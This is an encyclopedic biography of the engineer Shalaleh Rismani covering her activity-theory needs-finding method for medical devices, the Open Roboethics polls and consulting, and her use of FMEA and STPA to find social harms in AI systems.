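# Shalaleh Rismani: career and research, from UBC engineering and roboethics to McGill and Mila

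## Engineering at UBC and a method for finding design needs

Shalaleh Rismani is a Canadian engineer who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems harm people, and how methods from safety engineering can help developers find those harms early. She is a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University in Montreal. Her profile page at Mila, the Quebec AI research institute, lists AI ethics, risk analysis, safety engineering and human-robot interaction among her topics.

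Rismani earned her first two degrees at the University of British Columbia (UBC): a bachelor's in mechanical engineering, specialising in mechatronics, which combines mechanics, electronics and computer control, and a master's in biomedical engineering, with a thesis in 2017. In an older Mila profile, she also mentions several robotics internships during her bachelor's degree. According to the Open Roboethics Institute, AJung Moon founded the group in 2012, and Rismani was one of three directors when it became a non-profit in 2017; she is now its executive director. She went on to doctoral research in electrical and computer engineering at McGill, in the laboratory on responsible autonomy and system ethics. Moon directs the laboratory, according to McGill University's *AJung Moon* page. By 2022 Rismani was also working with researchers at Google on two safety engineering methods, Failure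 Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). She later took up her postdoctoral post.

Roboethics is the study of ethical questions raised by the design and use of robots. Responsible AI is research and company practice aimed at finding and reducing the social and ethical harms of AI systems. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2022) distinguished seven occupations in this field, from data scientist to policy analyst. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it, studied as one system.

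A failure mode is a particular way a part, function or step can go wrong, as when a bicycle tyre punctures. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions, even if no part has broken. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) give the example of workers repairing a steep roof with bare edges, who could fall without anything breaking. A harm is an adverse effect on a person, a group, society or the environment. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that harm can occur while every component works as intended, because people, technology and organisations can interact badly. Usage varies elsewhere, and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) noted that researchers had no agreed definitions of harm, failure and risk for machine learning systems.

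### Medical devices for low-resource hospitals

Rismani's first research was about medical devices. Her master's thesis, *Use of activity theory as basis for a novel needs-finding technique*, starts from a World Health Organization (WHO) finding that hospitals in low- and middle-income countries do not have enough suitable devices. Rismani and Van der Loos give the background in a 2017 conference paper on the same work, *Improving Needs-Finding Techniques for Medical Device Development at Low Resource Environments*. Africa and South Asia had 40% of the world's population and 54% of its burden of disease, according to figures from 2004. Rich countries spent much more on healthcare technology research. Hospitals in poorer countries bought most of their devices from companies in rich ones or received them as donations. These countries had little local manufacturing, and their governments had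 few resources for monitoring equipment. Rismani and Van der Loos write that the result was "a graveyard of unused medical devices" alongside a lack of appropriate equipment when staff needed it.

The WHO named three areas for improvement: health systems, market and financing conditions, and the understanding of design needs. Rismani worked on the third. Needs-finding is the first stage of a design process, in which a team works out what has to change and for whom. The US Agency for International Development had reported in 2015 that devices took considerably longer to get from a first prototype to widespread use in poorer countries, and that most companies did not fully understand the problem they were designing for. In the thesis, Rismani argues that existing methods, which designers had developed mainly for rich countries, gave a team no explicit way to identify and combine social, economic,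 political, technical and clinical constraints.

### Activity Theory and the four steps

For that she turned to Activity Theory, a framework from Russian psychology that began with Lev Vygotsky and Aleksei Leontiev. Its unit of analysis is the activity, in which a person pursues a goal using tools and among other people. Each activity is described as an "activity system", whose components include a subject (the person who acts), an object, tools, a community and an outcome. According to *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics*, Yrjö Engeström added rules and the division of labour to the original framework. These additions matter in a hospital, where what a surgeon can do with a device depends on who cleans it and who pays for it.

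Rismani modified the activity system to include technology explicitly. Her version has two entries each for tools, rules and division of labour, instead of the usual one, so that a team describes the device and its demands separately from the customs, skills and budgets around it. She also added an entry for time. *Use of activity theory-based need finding for biomedical device development* (Rismani, Ratto and Van der Loos, 2016) presented the method at a biomedical engineering conference that August, before the fuller test of 2017.

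The technique has four steps, which a team begins after some preliminary research and field observation. First the team identifies the main stakeholders and their activities. Next it builds an activity system for each activity, starting with the subject, objective, outcome, time and community, and then filling in the instruments, rules and division of labour. Rismani and Van der Loos illustrate this second step with an orthopaedic surgeon in Uganda who operates to fix a fractured femur, the thigh bone:

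| Element | Entry for the surgery |
|---|---|
| Subject | Orthopaedic surgeon |
| Objective | To provide care to the patient |
| Time | During the surgery |
| Outcome | A properly fixed femur |
| Community | Nurse, sterilisation staff, hospital administrators |
| Physical instruments | Surgical drill, screws, plates, dressing, sutures |
| Non-physical instruments | Surgical experience, operating-room protocols |
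| Technical rules | The drill needs power, and staff must be able to sterilise it |
| Non-technical rules | Nurses often follow the physician's orders; administrators provide limited equipment because money is short |
| Division of labour around the technology | The scrub nurse prepares the drill; the sterilisation team sterilises it |
| Division of labour in general | The nurse makes sure the surgeon has scrubbed in; administrators allocate money and resources to the operating room |

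In the third step, the team looks for contradictions, which are points of conflict or tension within or between activity systems. In the fourth, it turns each contradiction into a need statement, a sentence that names a desired change, the people it is for, and a metric. The team draws the desired change from the contradiction and the metric from the outcome of the activity. It goes back to the activity systems to choose the statement's scope and wording.

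The paper's example stops at the activity system, but we can sketch the remaining steps from its entries. Staff must sterilise the drill, and the hospital can afford few drills. On a day with several fractures, these two rules conflict, so the surgeon either waits for the sterilisation team or operates without the right tool. A need statement based on this contradiction might call for a way to give surgeons in low-resource hospitals a sterile drill for every femur operation, and measure success by the share of fractures they fix properly and on time. A cheaper drill could meet this need, but so could faster sterilisation or a sterile cover for an ordinary drill. A team that looked only at the drill might well have missed faster sterilisation, because it concerns the division of labour.

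### The comparison with Stanford Biodesign

To see whether the technique improved on existing practice, Rismani compared it with the needs-finding stage of the Stanford Biodesign process, a well-known method for developing medical devices. A Biodesign team traces the cycle of care (the whole process of delivering care to the patient) and the flow of money to identify the major stakeholders. It then collects observations, writes problem statements about the inadequacies it has seen, and turns these into need statements. Rismani borrowed the definition of a need statement from Biodesign, so both techniques aim to produce the same kind of statement, but through different steps.

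Rismani facilitated two-hour workshops with seven teams of biomedical engineering students, 30 people in total. Each team brought two design problems it had already researched and worked on one with each technique. To avoid bias, the workshop materials called Biodesign "Method A" and the new technique "Method B". The order was random, with three teams starting with Biodesign and four with the new technique. The plan allowed about 45 minutes for each technique, but teams took between 30 and 60. Because no team applied both techniques to the same problem, differences in a team's results could come from the problems as well as the techniques.

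Rismani and Van der Loos first checked how closely the need statements followed from the notes teams made while developing them. The share of words in a need statement that also appeared in the team's notes averaged 29.8% for the new technique and 25.8% for Biodesign. Words from the need statement made up 9.5% of all words in the notes for the new technique and 8.9% for Biodesign. Neither difference was statistically significant.

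Rismani and Van der Loos conclude from this that the two techniques were equally successful in guiding teams from ideas to need statements, but the test is too weak to support that conclusion. With seven pairs of results, a two-tailed paired t-test at the 5% level detects a difference only if its average exceeds about 0.93 standard deviations of the paired differences (the critical value, 2.45, divided by the square root of seven), so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either technique. The ratios also measure continuity rather than quality, since a team can carry its words from a poor analysis into a poor need statement.

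The second analysis bears more directly on the promise of a fuller view. Two researchers sorted phrases from the notes into the categories of PESTLE, a standard checklist for studying an environment (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental), with "clinical" as a seventh. The average share of the notes in each category was as follows:

| Category | New technique (%) | Biodesign (%) |
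|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| Technological | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Economic | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Political | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Environmental | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Social | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Legal | 2.8 | 0.4 |

If the new technique drew attention to the world around the device, the clinical and technological shares should be lower than with Biodesign and the other five should be higher. The results faintly fit this pattern, as the other five categories make up 34.8% of the notes for the new technique and 29.5% for Biodesign. But the economic and environmental shares were slightly lower with the new technique, and no difference in any single category was significant.

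The sorting was also unreliable. The two coders agreed 97.09% of the time, but their kappa coefficient, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.34. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so these figures imply a chance agreement of about 96%. This can happen when most phrases fall outside any given category, because the coders agree whenever they both leave a phrase out. They often disagreed about which phrases belonged in a category, and that noise can hide a real difference between techniques.

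The new technique did better in the participants' own opinions. Each person answered five open questions, and commercial software scored how positive the answers were. Answers about finding an appropriate scope averaged 0.467 for the new technique and 0.104 for Biodesign (p = 0.003), and answers about defining a desired change averaged 0.390 and 0.081 (p = 0.0001). Because they were testing five questions, Rismani and Van der Loos required a p-value below 0.01, which only these two results met. The result for finding context-specific words narrowly missed that threshold (p = 0.02), yet the paper's conclusion lists wording among the things participants thought the technique did better. Answers about defining a metric showed no clear difference (p = 0.3) and were lukewarm for both techniques, neither of which has an explicit procedure for choosing a metric.

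The two researchers also read the questionnaires for recurring themes, and this time they agreed much more closely (kappa 0.73). Participants found Biodesign easier to learn and use. They described it as more linear and less structured, with more reliance on brainstorming and discussion. The new technique gave them prompts about a problem's context as well as its stakeholders, and one participant praised it for making a team "explicitly consider some implicit issues".

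In the paper's abstract, Rismani and Van der Loos state that the technique "allows for a more comprehensive analysis of the problem scope". They qualify this in the conclusion, writing that the participants' answers support the claim but the analysis of the design notes does not. If "comprehensive" means covering more kinds of issue, the study gives little reason to believe it. Rismani's narrower claim in her thesis fits the results better. She accepts that the two techniques covered social, economic, clinical and technical issues equally, and suggests that the strength of hers is connecting those issues, which helps a team set the scope of a problem and name the desired change.

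That is plausible, since contradictions are by definition connections between elements, and participants said looking for them helped. But the claim rests on what students wrote right after a workshop led by the person who developed the technique. None of the paper's four analyses had clinicians, or anyone else outside the study, judge whether the need statements were better.

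## Open Roboethics, from public polls to ethics consulting

By 2015, two years before she finished her master's thesis, Rismani belonged to the Open Roboethics initiative, a volunteer group at UBC that polled the public about robots. The Open Roboethics Institute's *About Us* page names AJung Moon as its only founder. Millar and Moon's *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* calls Moon a co-founder but names no others. The institute also thanks five "founding members and advisors", including Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics, and Machiel Van der Loos, who co-wrote the papers on Rismani's thesis work. Rismani is not among them, and none of these sources supports calling her a co-founder.

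Rismani is more accurately described as a founding director of the institute, which she, Moon and Millar directed in 2017. Before then she was a member, and UBC News listed her as one in 2015 when it offered journalists interviews about the initiative's best-known poll. Moon led the organisation for ten years. The present team took over the directorship in 2022, with Rismani as its leader and Moon as an advisor.

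### The 2015 poll on autonomous weapons

The poll compared remotely operated weapons, such as military drones, with lethal autonomous weapons. A person in another place decides when a remotely operated weapon uses lethal force, while an autonomous weapon makes that decision without human intervention. The initiative cited the Martens Clause, a passage in the additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions, as a reason to ask the public. Under the clause, people in cases not covered by existing law are still protected by humane principles and "the dictates of the public conscience". UBC News announced that the initiative would present the results at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons that November.

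The Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) reports on an online survey of 1,002 people in 54 countries. Volunteers prepared the survey in 14 language versions, including English and two forms of written Chinese. Rismani helped with the translations, the data analysis and the report. Moon led the survey design, for which the credits do not list Rismani.

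| Question, in brief | Most common answer | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If your country goes to war, would you support autonomous over remotely operated weapons? | No | 71% | 1,000 |
| If another country attacks yours, would you rather face autonomous weapons? | No, remotely operated ones | 60% | 1,002 |
| If certain types of autonomous weapon are to be banned internationally, which should be? | All of them | 67% | 957 |
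| Should anyone develop or use autonomous weapons? | No | 56% | 915 |

The initiative and UBC News both reported the 67% as the share of people who wanted an international ban. But the question was which types a ban should cover, on the assumption that there would be one. People who opposed any ban could answer "none of the above", as 14% did, but undecided people had no "I am not sure" option, which the two questions about war had included. The last question in the table is closer to a direct test, and 56% were against. It was about development and use, though, so the poll has no clean measure of support for a treaty.

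Another widely quoted result, that 85% opposed offensive use, is the sum of the 56% who rejected the weapons altogether and the 29% who would allow countries to develop them but never use them, or to use them only in defence.

The sample is a bigger problem. Anyone could take the survey, volunteers spread the link, and the initiative asked readers to share it with friends and colleagues. People who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Of the 1,002 respondents, 583 came from five countries: the United States, Canada, South Korea, Mexico and the United Kingdom. The poll is decent evidence that most respondents disliked autonomous weapons, but it cannot support UBC News's opening statement that "public opinion is against" them.

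Millar and Moon later looked at how the wording of such polls can bias the answers. They mainly distinguish questions about a technology from questions about one application of it. If a pollster asks whether a government should use autonomous weapons against terrorism, people can answer from their views on terrorism alone. Millar and Moon show this by replacing the weapon with "phased cyclotrons", which leaves the question just as easy to answer. The *Washington Post* reported a 2012 poll on drone strikes against terrorist suspects under the headline "The American Public Loves Drones". In their view, the poll mostly measured approval of killing the suspects.

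Millar and Moon also describe two psychological effects. Words that provoke anger or disgust, such as "terrorist", can make people more punitive. Presenting a robot as a guardian or protector can make people sympathise with it. They admit that researchers still have to establish how much either effect matters in real polls.

Millar and Moon also find a fault in their own survey. Respondents chose the main reason to support autonomous weapons and the main reason to reject them from lists of arguments before answering whether anyone should develop or use such weapons. The lists could have influenced that answer, and Millar and Moon write that they should ideally have come last. They add that open-ended questions would have worked better but were impractical in so many languages. They do not discuss the wording of the ban question.

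### Generation R and the safety inspectors

In 2017 the institute's directors also launched a consultancy, Generation R, with Moon as chief executive and Rismani as chief innovation officer. In Richmond News' *B.C. firm tackles ethical challenges of artificial intelligence*, Moon said the firm's ethics road maps were partly meant to make up for gaps in legislation. Its client in that article was Technical Safety BC (formerly the BC Safety Authority), which oversees electrical systems, boilers, elevators and other equipment in British Columbia.

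The authority's safety officers use software called the Resource Allocation Program to help them choose which permits to inspect. The old version scored each permit by multiplying a fixed set of factors by fixed weights and adding up the results. If the thresholds were 80 and 200, for example, the program would waive an electrical permit that scored below 80, mark one above 200 as "Mandatory", and leave the rest to the officer's discretion. Officers could still skip a "Mandatory" inspection if they gave a reason. The new version would use machine learning to estimate the probability that an officer would find a serious hazard, meaning one rated 3 or more on the authority's scale from 0 to 5.

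Generation R Consulting interviewed 21 people at the authority, from safety officers to senior leaders, for its *Ethics Analysis of Predictive Algorithms* (2017). The consultants looked for conflicts over transparency, professional autonomy, fairness, accountability and public perception.

Many of the problems had begun with the old program. Some officers thought its score measured the risk at a site, while others thought it only set the order of their work. Their screens showed a breakdown of the score, but none of them mentioned it when the consultants asked how the program worked. One officer complained of "driving past things that I know I should be doing" to reach a site that the computer had ranked higher.

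Machine learning added the danger of a feedback loop, because the program learns from the officers' own inspections. The consultants imagined a region where contractors of one ethnic group do most of the work and the program happens to predict more hazards. Officers come to believe that the group breaks the rules, so they inspect its members more often. They then record more violations, and the program raises its predictions again. The consultants knew of no discrimination at the authority. They also warned that an officer who visits a site because of a high prediction may be more inclined to rate a hazard as serious, which would make the program look more accurate than it is.

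Senior leaders and officers had different ideas of fairness. Senior leaders wanted to send officers where permits most needed attention. Officers wanted to give enough attention to every area they covered, and they sometimes thought it fairer to educate a contractor than to record a violation.

Generation R made five main recommendations:

- Define what the program is for.
- Involve safety officers in its design.
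- Decide openly how much to rely on the machine and how to handle its errors.
- Monitor its performance, the officers' trust in it, and any sign of discrimination.
- Tell staff which conclusions its output can and cannot support.

In their more detailed advice, the consultants suggested separating the prediction from command-like labels such as "Mandatory", adding a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and letting permit applicants opt out of some uses of their data. They also pointed out that missing a hazard in a school is worse than missing one in a single-family house, so the authority should decide what risk it would accept for each type of building. It could also inspect the most sensitive sites whatever the program predicted.

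The consultants did not interview members of the public or "duty holders", the people responsible for the equipment, because they considered this outside the project's scope. This is a gap, since the contractors in the discrimination example are duty holders. The analysis covers the values of the authority's staff much better than the objections that the people they inspect might have.

A program that searches inspection records can turn up patterns nobody was looking for, including patterns about particular people or groups. Generation R advised managers to decide how the authority should use such incidental findings, and suggested giving the findings to trained staff who would design educational programmes, separately from everyday inspections. In her 2018 talk *How can we design ethical AI systems*, Rismani said the consultants followed up with a workshop on the organisation's values,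 then worked with the client to write a policy on incidental findings. The policy was meant to let any employee act on such a finding.

In the same talk, Rismani listed AI principles from the engineering association IEEE, the British government, Microsoft, Google and SAP. She thought that principles already existed, even if no international set did. She saw the challenge as understanding the ethical needs of each organisation and AI application through a systematic process, then identifying particular solutions. In the inspectors' case, for example, leaders and officers could all endorse "fairness" and still disagree about where an officer should go on a given morning.

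Working this way also brings in the client's interests. Rismani's slide on "AI ethics risk" put commercial loss and failure to launch alongside societal and environmental issues, and the Open Roboethics Institute's *Case Study* on the project describes ethical risks as "barriers to success". A consultant who defines risk like this has more reason to help a product launch smoothly than to advise against launching it, but Generation R did write that an ethics analysis could help an organisation reject a technology.

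The client was pleased, and Abraham van Poortvliet, then its vice-president for data analytics, especially valued the effort to put the findings in the company's business language. Technical Safety BC later wrote on its blog that it was using a predictive algorithm to support clients and safety officers. Neither statement includes results on whether the advice made inspections fairer or more effective. Generation R has since merged into the Open Roboethics Institute.

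### A toolkit, driver surveys and a robot butler

The consulting work also led to Foresight into AI Ethics, a free step-by-step guide that the Open Roboethics Institute released in 2019. According to the institute's *Gaining Foresight into AI Ethics* page, users identify the main stakeholders, consider possible ethical challenges and draw up a road map for their project. The institute has since worked on a version for healthcare.

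Rismani continued doing survey research with Millar and Moon, this time on cars. *Driver perceptions of advanced driver assistance systems and safety* (Le Page, Millar and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 1,018 people about features such as lane keeping and parking assistance. At least 70% of drivers activated a feature most or all of the time, yet at least 40% felt these systems often compromised their safety. Most had learned to use them by trying them on the road.

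A related survey listed on Rismani's Mila page found that up to 67% of participants never or rarely used optional features such as adaptive cruise control. The results may be compatible because, as Le Page and her co-authors suggest, cars often switch some features on by default. If so, frequent use is weak evidence that drivers want a feature or understand it.

In 2021 the institute, Moon's McGill laboratory and staff at the University of Waterloo organised a robot design competition at RO-MAN, a robotics conference. Entrants programmed a simulated robot that fetched things in a family home, where a teenager might ask it for alcohol. The paper *Roboethics as a Design Challenge*, which Rismani co-wrote, presents the competition as a way to turn ethical questions into an engineering task for anyone with basic programming skills.

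Only one team entered, four graduate students from the University of Toronto. Their robot, Jeeves, followed the mother's priorities and would not deliver alcohol while she was out. The judges found the rules clear but easily undermined, and asked what Jeeves should do if the mother was drunk, if a second adult disagreed with her, or if the daughter needed the mother's gun against an armed thief. The Open Roboethics Institute's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* reports a poll of 172 people. About 43% thought the design dealt with the ethical challenges effectively, and about 60% disliked its assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. A second competition in 2022 attracted five entries.

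In 2021, the institute also began setting up learning hubs at McGill, Waterloo and the University of Guelph. Undergraduates read and discuss AI ethics at these hubs. In 2024, the institute published a guide for students who want to start their own.

### Robots at work and Canada's AI strategy

Under Rismani, the institute has returned to the inspectors' project's concern with people who have to work with a machine that someone else chose. It held roundtables on robots and workers at the Canadian Robotics Council's symposiums in 2024 and 2025. Rismani hosted the second, where participants helped adapt the institute's toolkit to robots, according to the council's *From Dialogue to Design* (2025) programme. The institute had originally designed the toolkit for AI without a physical body.

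These discussions led to a brief for the federal government's consultation on AI. In *How Canada Should Navigate the Tension Between Jobs and AI-Driven Automation*, Rismani, Moon and colleagues (2026) argue that companies usually involve workers too late, often only for training after installation. This damages trust, and the company may get little from the robot or abandon it. Canada's 2024 budget had set aside $50 million over four years to retrain workers affected by AI. Rismani and colleagues argue that such programmes will fail unless small and medium-sized companies, which make up 99% of the country's employers, feel able to introduce the technology.

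Their main proposal is a new role, the "automation steward", a worker trained to represent colleagues from the time a company starts considering robots. They also want governments to teach start-ups how to involve workers, and existing technology test sites to examine effects on society. They propose trials of profit-sharing, joint worker-manager committees, and grants that depend on worker engagement and job satisfaction.

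The case for early involvement is sensible, but it rests largely on what participants agreed at the roundtables and on projects from the government-funded Future Skills Centre. People who attend a session on involving workers are likely to favour the idea, much as people with strong views on weapons were likely to answer the 2015 poll. The brief does not compare companies that consulted workers early with companies that did not. Rismani and colleagues recognise that participation could become symbolic. Stewards would face that risk, because the proposal gives them a say in buying decisions but no stated power to block a purchase.

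The government's consultation lasted 30 days in autumn 2025. According to ICLMG (2026), a Canadian civil liberties coalition, 160 civil society organisations launched their own People's Consultation on AI in response to the government's poor record on consulting the public. The Open Roboethics Institute contributed to both. In February 2026 it hosted an evening session, announced in its *Community Roundtable*, to help people without technical training write submissions to the People's Consultation.

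## Analysing failures and hazards in AI, at McGill and with Google

Rismani did her doctorate in Moon's laboratory at McGill while she worked for the institute. Her polls and consulting had dealt with what people value, but in her doctoral research she studied how a development team can identify, before release, the ways its AI system might harm someone. McGill scheduled the defence of her thesis, *Built In, Not Bolted On: Operationalizing System Safety for AI*, for 12 August 2025, according to the university's *PhD defence of Shalaleh Rismani* (2025). In the abstract, Rismani argues that changes to a model alone cannot prevent these harms, because many come from how people develop and deploy the system.

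For the part of her thesis about organisations, Rismani used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system theoretic process analysis (STPA). Researchers at Google co-wrote two of the papers. The 2022 preprint of *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* lists her affiliations as Google Research and McGill. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) credit part of their funding to her "part-time internship at Google Research" and the rest to Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council.

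### FMEA and the risk priority number

Engineers have used FMEA since 1949, including on the space shuttle and American nuclear power plants. It breaks a system into parts and works through them in order:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of a process.
2. List the failure modes of each function or step.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity.
4. Describe the cause and score how likely it is to occur.
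5. Describe the controls that could reveal the failure and score how hard it is to detect.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
7. Recommend actions, usually starting with the highest numbers.

Each score runs from 1 to 10, so the risk priority number ranges from 1 to 1,000. In the example below, from *Beyond the ML Model*, the function is to filter sensitive records out of an image generator's training data. The scores are illustrative judgements rather than measurements.

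| Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sensitive data stays in | Nobody required a filter | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Some of the sensitive data stays in | Wrong filter threshold | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Harmless data goes too | Wrong filter threshold | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

A leaky filter has a risk score almost four times that of a missing one because, although slightly less severe, it is more likely and harder to notice. Developers can check before training whether anyone filtered the data, but they find a leak by watching what the finished model generates.

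On the usual detection scale, 10 means hardest to detect. The 2022 preprint instead gives 10 to the failures a team is most likely to detect, yet still treats a higher risk priority number as a higher risk. This is probably a slip, but it would matter to anyone who followed it. Reversing the detection scores in the table changes the three numbers to 360, 378 and 504, and makes removing harmless data look like the most urgent problem.

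Multiplying the scores can also hide a serious failure. A failure that scores only 2 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 5 for detection also comes to 80, the same as leaving all the sensitive data in. A team therefore has to look at severity separately too.

Rismani and Moon published on FMEA for AI in 2021. In April 2022, Rismani presented a "Social FMEA" in an online talk, which the University of Chicago announced in *How Do AI Systems “break” Socially and Ethically* (2022). She combined the steps of FMEA with Jason Millar's concept of social failure modes to look for social and ethical failures when an AI system interacts with a person. For example, a hiring program could rank applicants exactly as its developers specified and still treat some of them unfairly. The severity of such a failure is much harder to score than that of a punctured tyre.

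### STPA and unsafe control

STPA comes from the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Engineers had long explained accidents as chains of broken parts and human errors, but this worked less well once software connected the parts of a system. In the early 2000s, Leveson proposed that safety is a property of the whole system and depends on whether people and machines keep its processes within safe limits. STPA applies this idea and, unlike FMEA, does not score likelihood.

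In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues apply the method's four steps to an early warning system under development in the Netherlands. The system predicts which premature babies will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before a clinician suspects it.

The analyst first identifies the stakeholders, what they value, and the losses they want to avoid. Here the losses include a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to a physician's reputation and a breach of privacy. The analyst then lists hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a clinician misdiagnosing the patient, and draws a boundary around the part of the system that the people involved can control.

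The next step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, takes control actions and receives feedback. It also has a way of making decisions and a "process model", which is its picture of the situation. In the sepsis example, the clinician decides when to order a blood test. The alarm is feedback if clinicians are free to ignore it, but it becomes a control action if the hospital requires them to act on it, since the program then constrains the clinician.

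In the third step, the analyst checks whether each control action could lead to a hazard if the controller does not take it, does take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Ordering the blood test too late would be an unsafe control action.

Finally, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, the circumstances that could produce each unsafe action, and writes safety requirements to prevent them. For example, a clinician who does not understand why an alarm went off might order the wrong test, so a requirement might be that the alarm shows which readings triggered it. An FMEA of the software would look for false or missing alarms, while STPA also covers correct alarms that the clinician misunderstands.

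### Interviews with 30 practitioners

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. She spoke to 11 researchers, nine analysts and advisers, eight managers and two engineers between June and August 2022, usually for an hour. After asking about their work, she introduced FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. They discussed each method for ten minutes, and she alternated which came first.

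Rismani and colleagues found that the practitioners, like researchers, had no common definition of risk. Some took it to mean harm to users or society, others a breach of their company's AI principles, and a few a violation of human rights. They usually began by reading about similar technologies and brainstorming what could go wrong. Engineers also tested models and compared results for different groups, while some managers examined how product teams worked. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews. But once a product was on the market, practitioners had no rigorous way to find harms and depended on reports from users, journalists and outside auditors.

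The biggest obstacles were organisational. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products and researchers for publishing papers, so a risk assessment looked like a delay. Some reviews were voluntary. Practitioners did not always know who was responsible for a dataset or component, and those who found a problem often could not make anyone fix it. Time was also short. One research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing a product.

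Practitioners liked FMEA's ordered steps and found it easy to name failures. One gave the example of a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes. But the practitioners thought FMEA gave them no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. One researcher also pointed out that a large model's functions have no clear boundaries, which makes it hard to list them separately.

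They thought STPA was better at showing how a system fits into a larger decision, and many liked that it starts with stakeholders and their values. But it was less familiar and would need more training and coordination between teams. An ethicist warned that any such diagram replaces social life with insufficient proxies. One product manager said both methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

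The interviews are good evidence about the obstacles, which the practitioners dealt with in their jobs. They are much weaker evidence about the methods, because Rismani recorded the first impressions of people who had no expertise in safety engineering and no time to comment properly on loss scenarios. Most of the practitioners were in North America, and they had reason to welcome more structure because assessing these risks was already their job. Only two were engineers, although engineering teams would have to supply much of the time and information.

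In an earlier interview study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) concluded that nobody had yet adequately adapted existing hazard analysis tools to AI. They approached 37 people and interviewed eight. The interviewees said that formal analysis was mostly confined to regulated industries, and that some organisations avoided looking for hazards in case they became liable for them. One had tried a new method at a company, where people liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for their schedule. Software also changes so often that analysts have to start again as soon as they finish, and people who cannot see how an algorithm works struggle to break it into parts.

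Rismani and her co-authors accept much of this and say that success depends on solving the organisational problems. They point out that medical device and car companies adopted safety engineering alongside new regulation and organisational changes. They took up the separate difficulty with opaque models in their next study.

### A text-to-image product at three stages

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues treated the model as a black box and analysed what surrounds it. Their case study was a product that generates images from written prompts, as artists might use it. To learn how people build and use such products, they held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated text-to-image models. Rismani then led an FMEA and an STPA at each of three stages, without adapting either method to look for social risks.

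| Stage | Failure modes | Unsafe control actions | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 | A filter for non-English text removes new English words |
| Combining the model with filters for prompts and images | 14 | 16 | The product team never sees the results of the image filter |
| Use by a filmmaker preparing a storyboard | 11 | 9 | The product blocks the filmmaker's choice of prompts |

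Twelve of the 22 failure modes in the first stage had clear social or ethical implications. For example, new words often come from marginalised groups, and if the language filter removes them as foreign, the model cannot learn what they mean. It may then be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for. In STPA terms, this filtering contributes to the hazard of a training dataset that lacks diverse representation. STPA also identified a problem between teams, in which the responsible AI team sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

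In the second stage, Rismani and her co-authors assumed that one team designed the filters and another adjusted the model. The product team could set the wrong limits on what the model generates, because it received no feedback from the image filter. Someone who tested only the model would miss this problem. The filters could also follow one group's social norms and work badly for everyone else.

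The third stage included more ordinary frustrations, such as poor images, tools that did not let the artist write prompts in their native language, and client instructions that came too late. But the artist might also choose an image that harms some of the audience. Rismani and her co-authors were careful about calling this a failure, since some art is meant to provoke.

The study shows that analysts can find plausible social problems without understanding how a model works internally, which partly answers Martelaro and his co-authors. Two of Rismani's co-authors on the interview study, Edgar Jatho and Josh Kroll, worked on the same question in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), which applies STPA to two other machine learning systems. The FMEA and STPA analyses of the image generator did not cover its inner workings, and Rismani and her co-authors left its architecture for later research.

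We also cannot tell how much the methods contributed. Rismani and her co-authors believed some of the problems were new to the literature, but they did not ask a comparison group to brainstorm without FMEA or STPA. They did not check whether the predicted problems occurred in a real product either. They call the analysis a proof of concept. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The appendix prints the same eight unsafe control actions for both the first and second stages, so readers cannot check the full lists.

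Each analysis took Rismani 10 to 12 hours, or 60 to 72 hours for all six, on top of the workshops and interviews. This is modest for a large company, but a team would have to revise the analyses whenever the product changed significantly. There is some evidence from ordinary software that the effort can be worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

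### PHASE, a version of STPA for AI

Roel Dobbe of TU Delft had already argued for system safety in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In *From Silos to Systems*, he, Rismani and Moon present Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. To develop it, Rismani applied the standard STPA handbook to the sepsis alarm, an automatic insulin system in Canada and the text-to-image storyboards. The insulin system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to choose each dose for people with diabetes without human approval.

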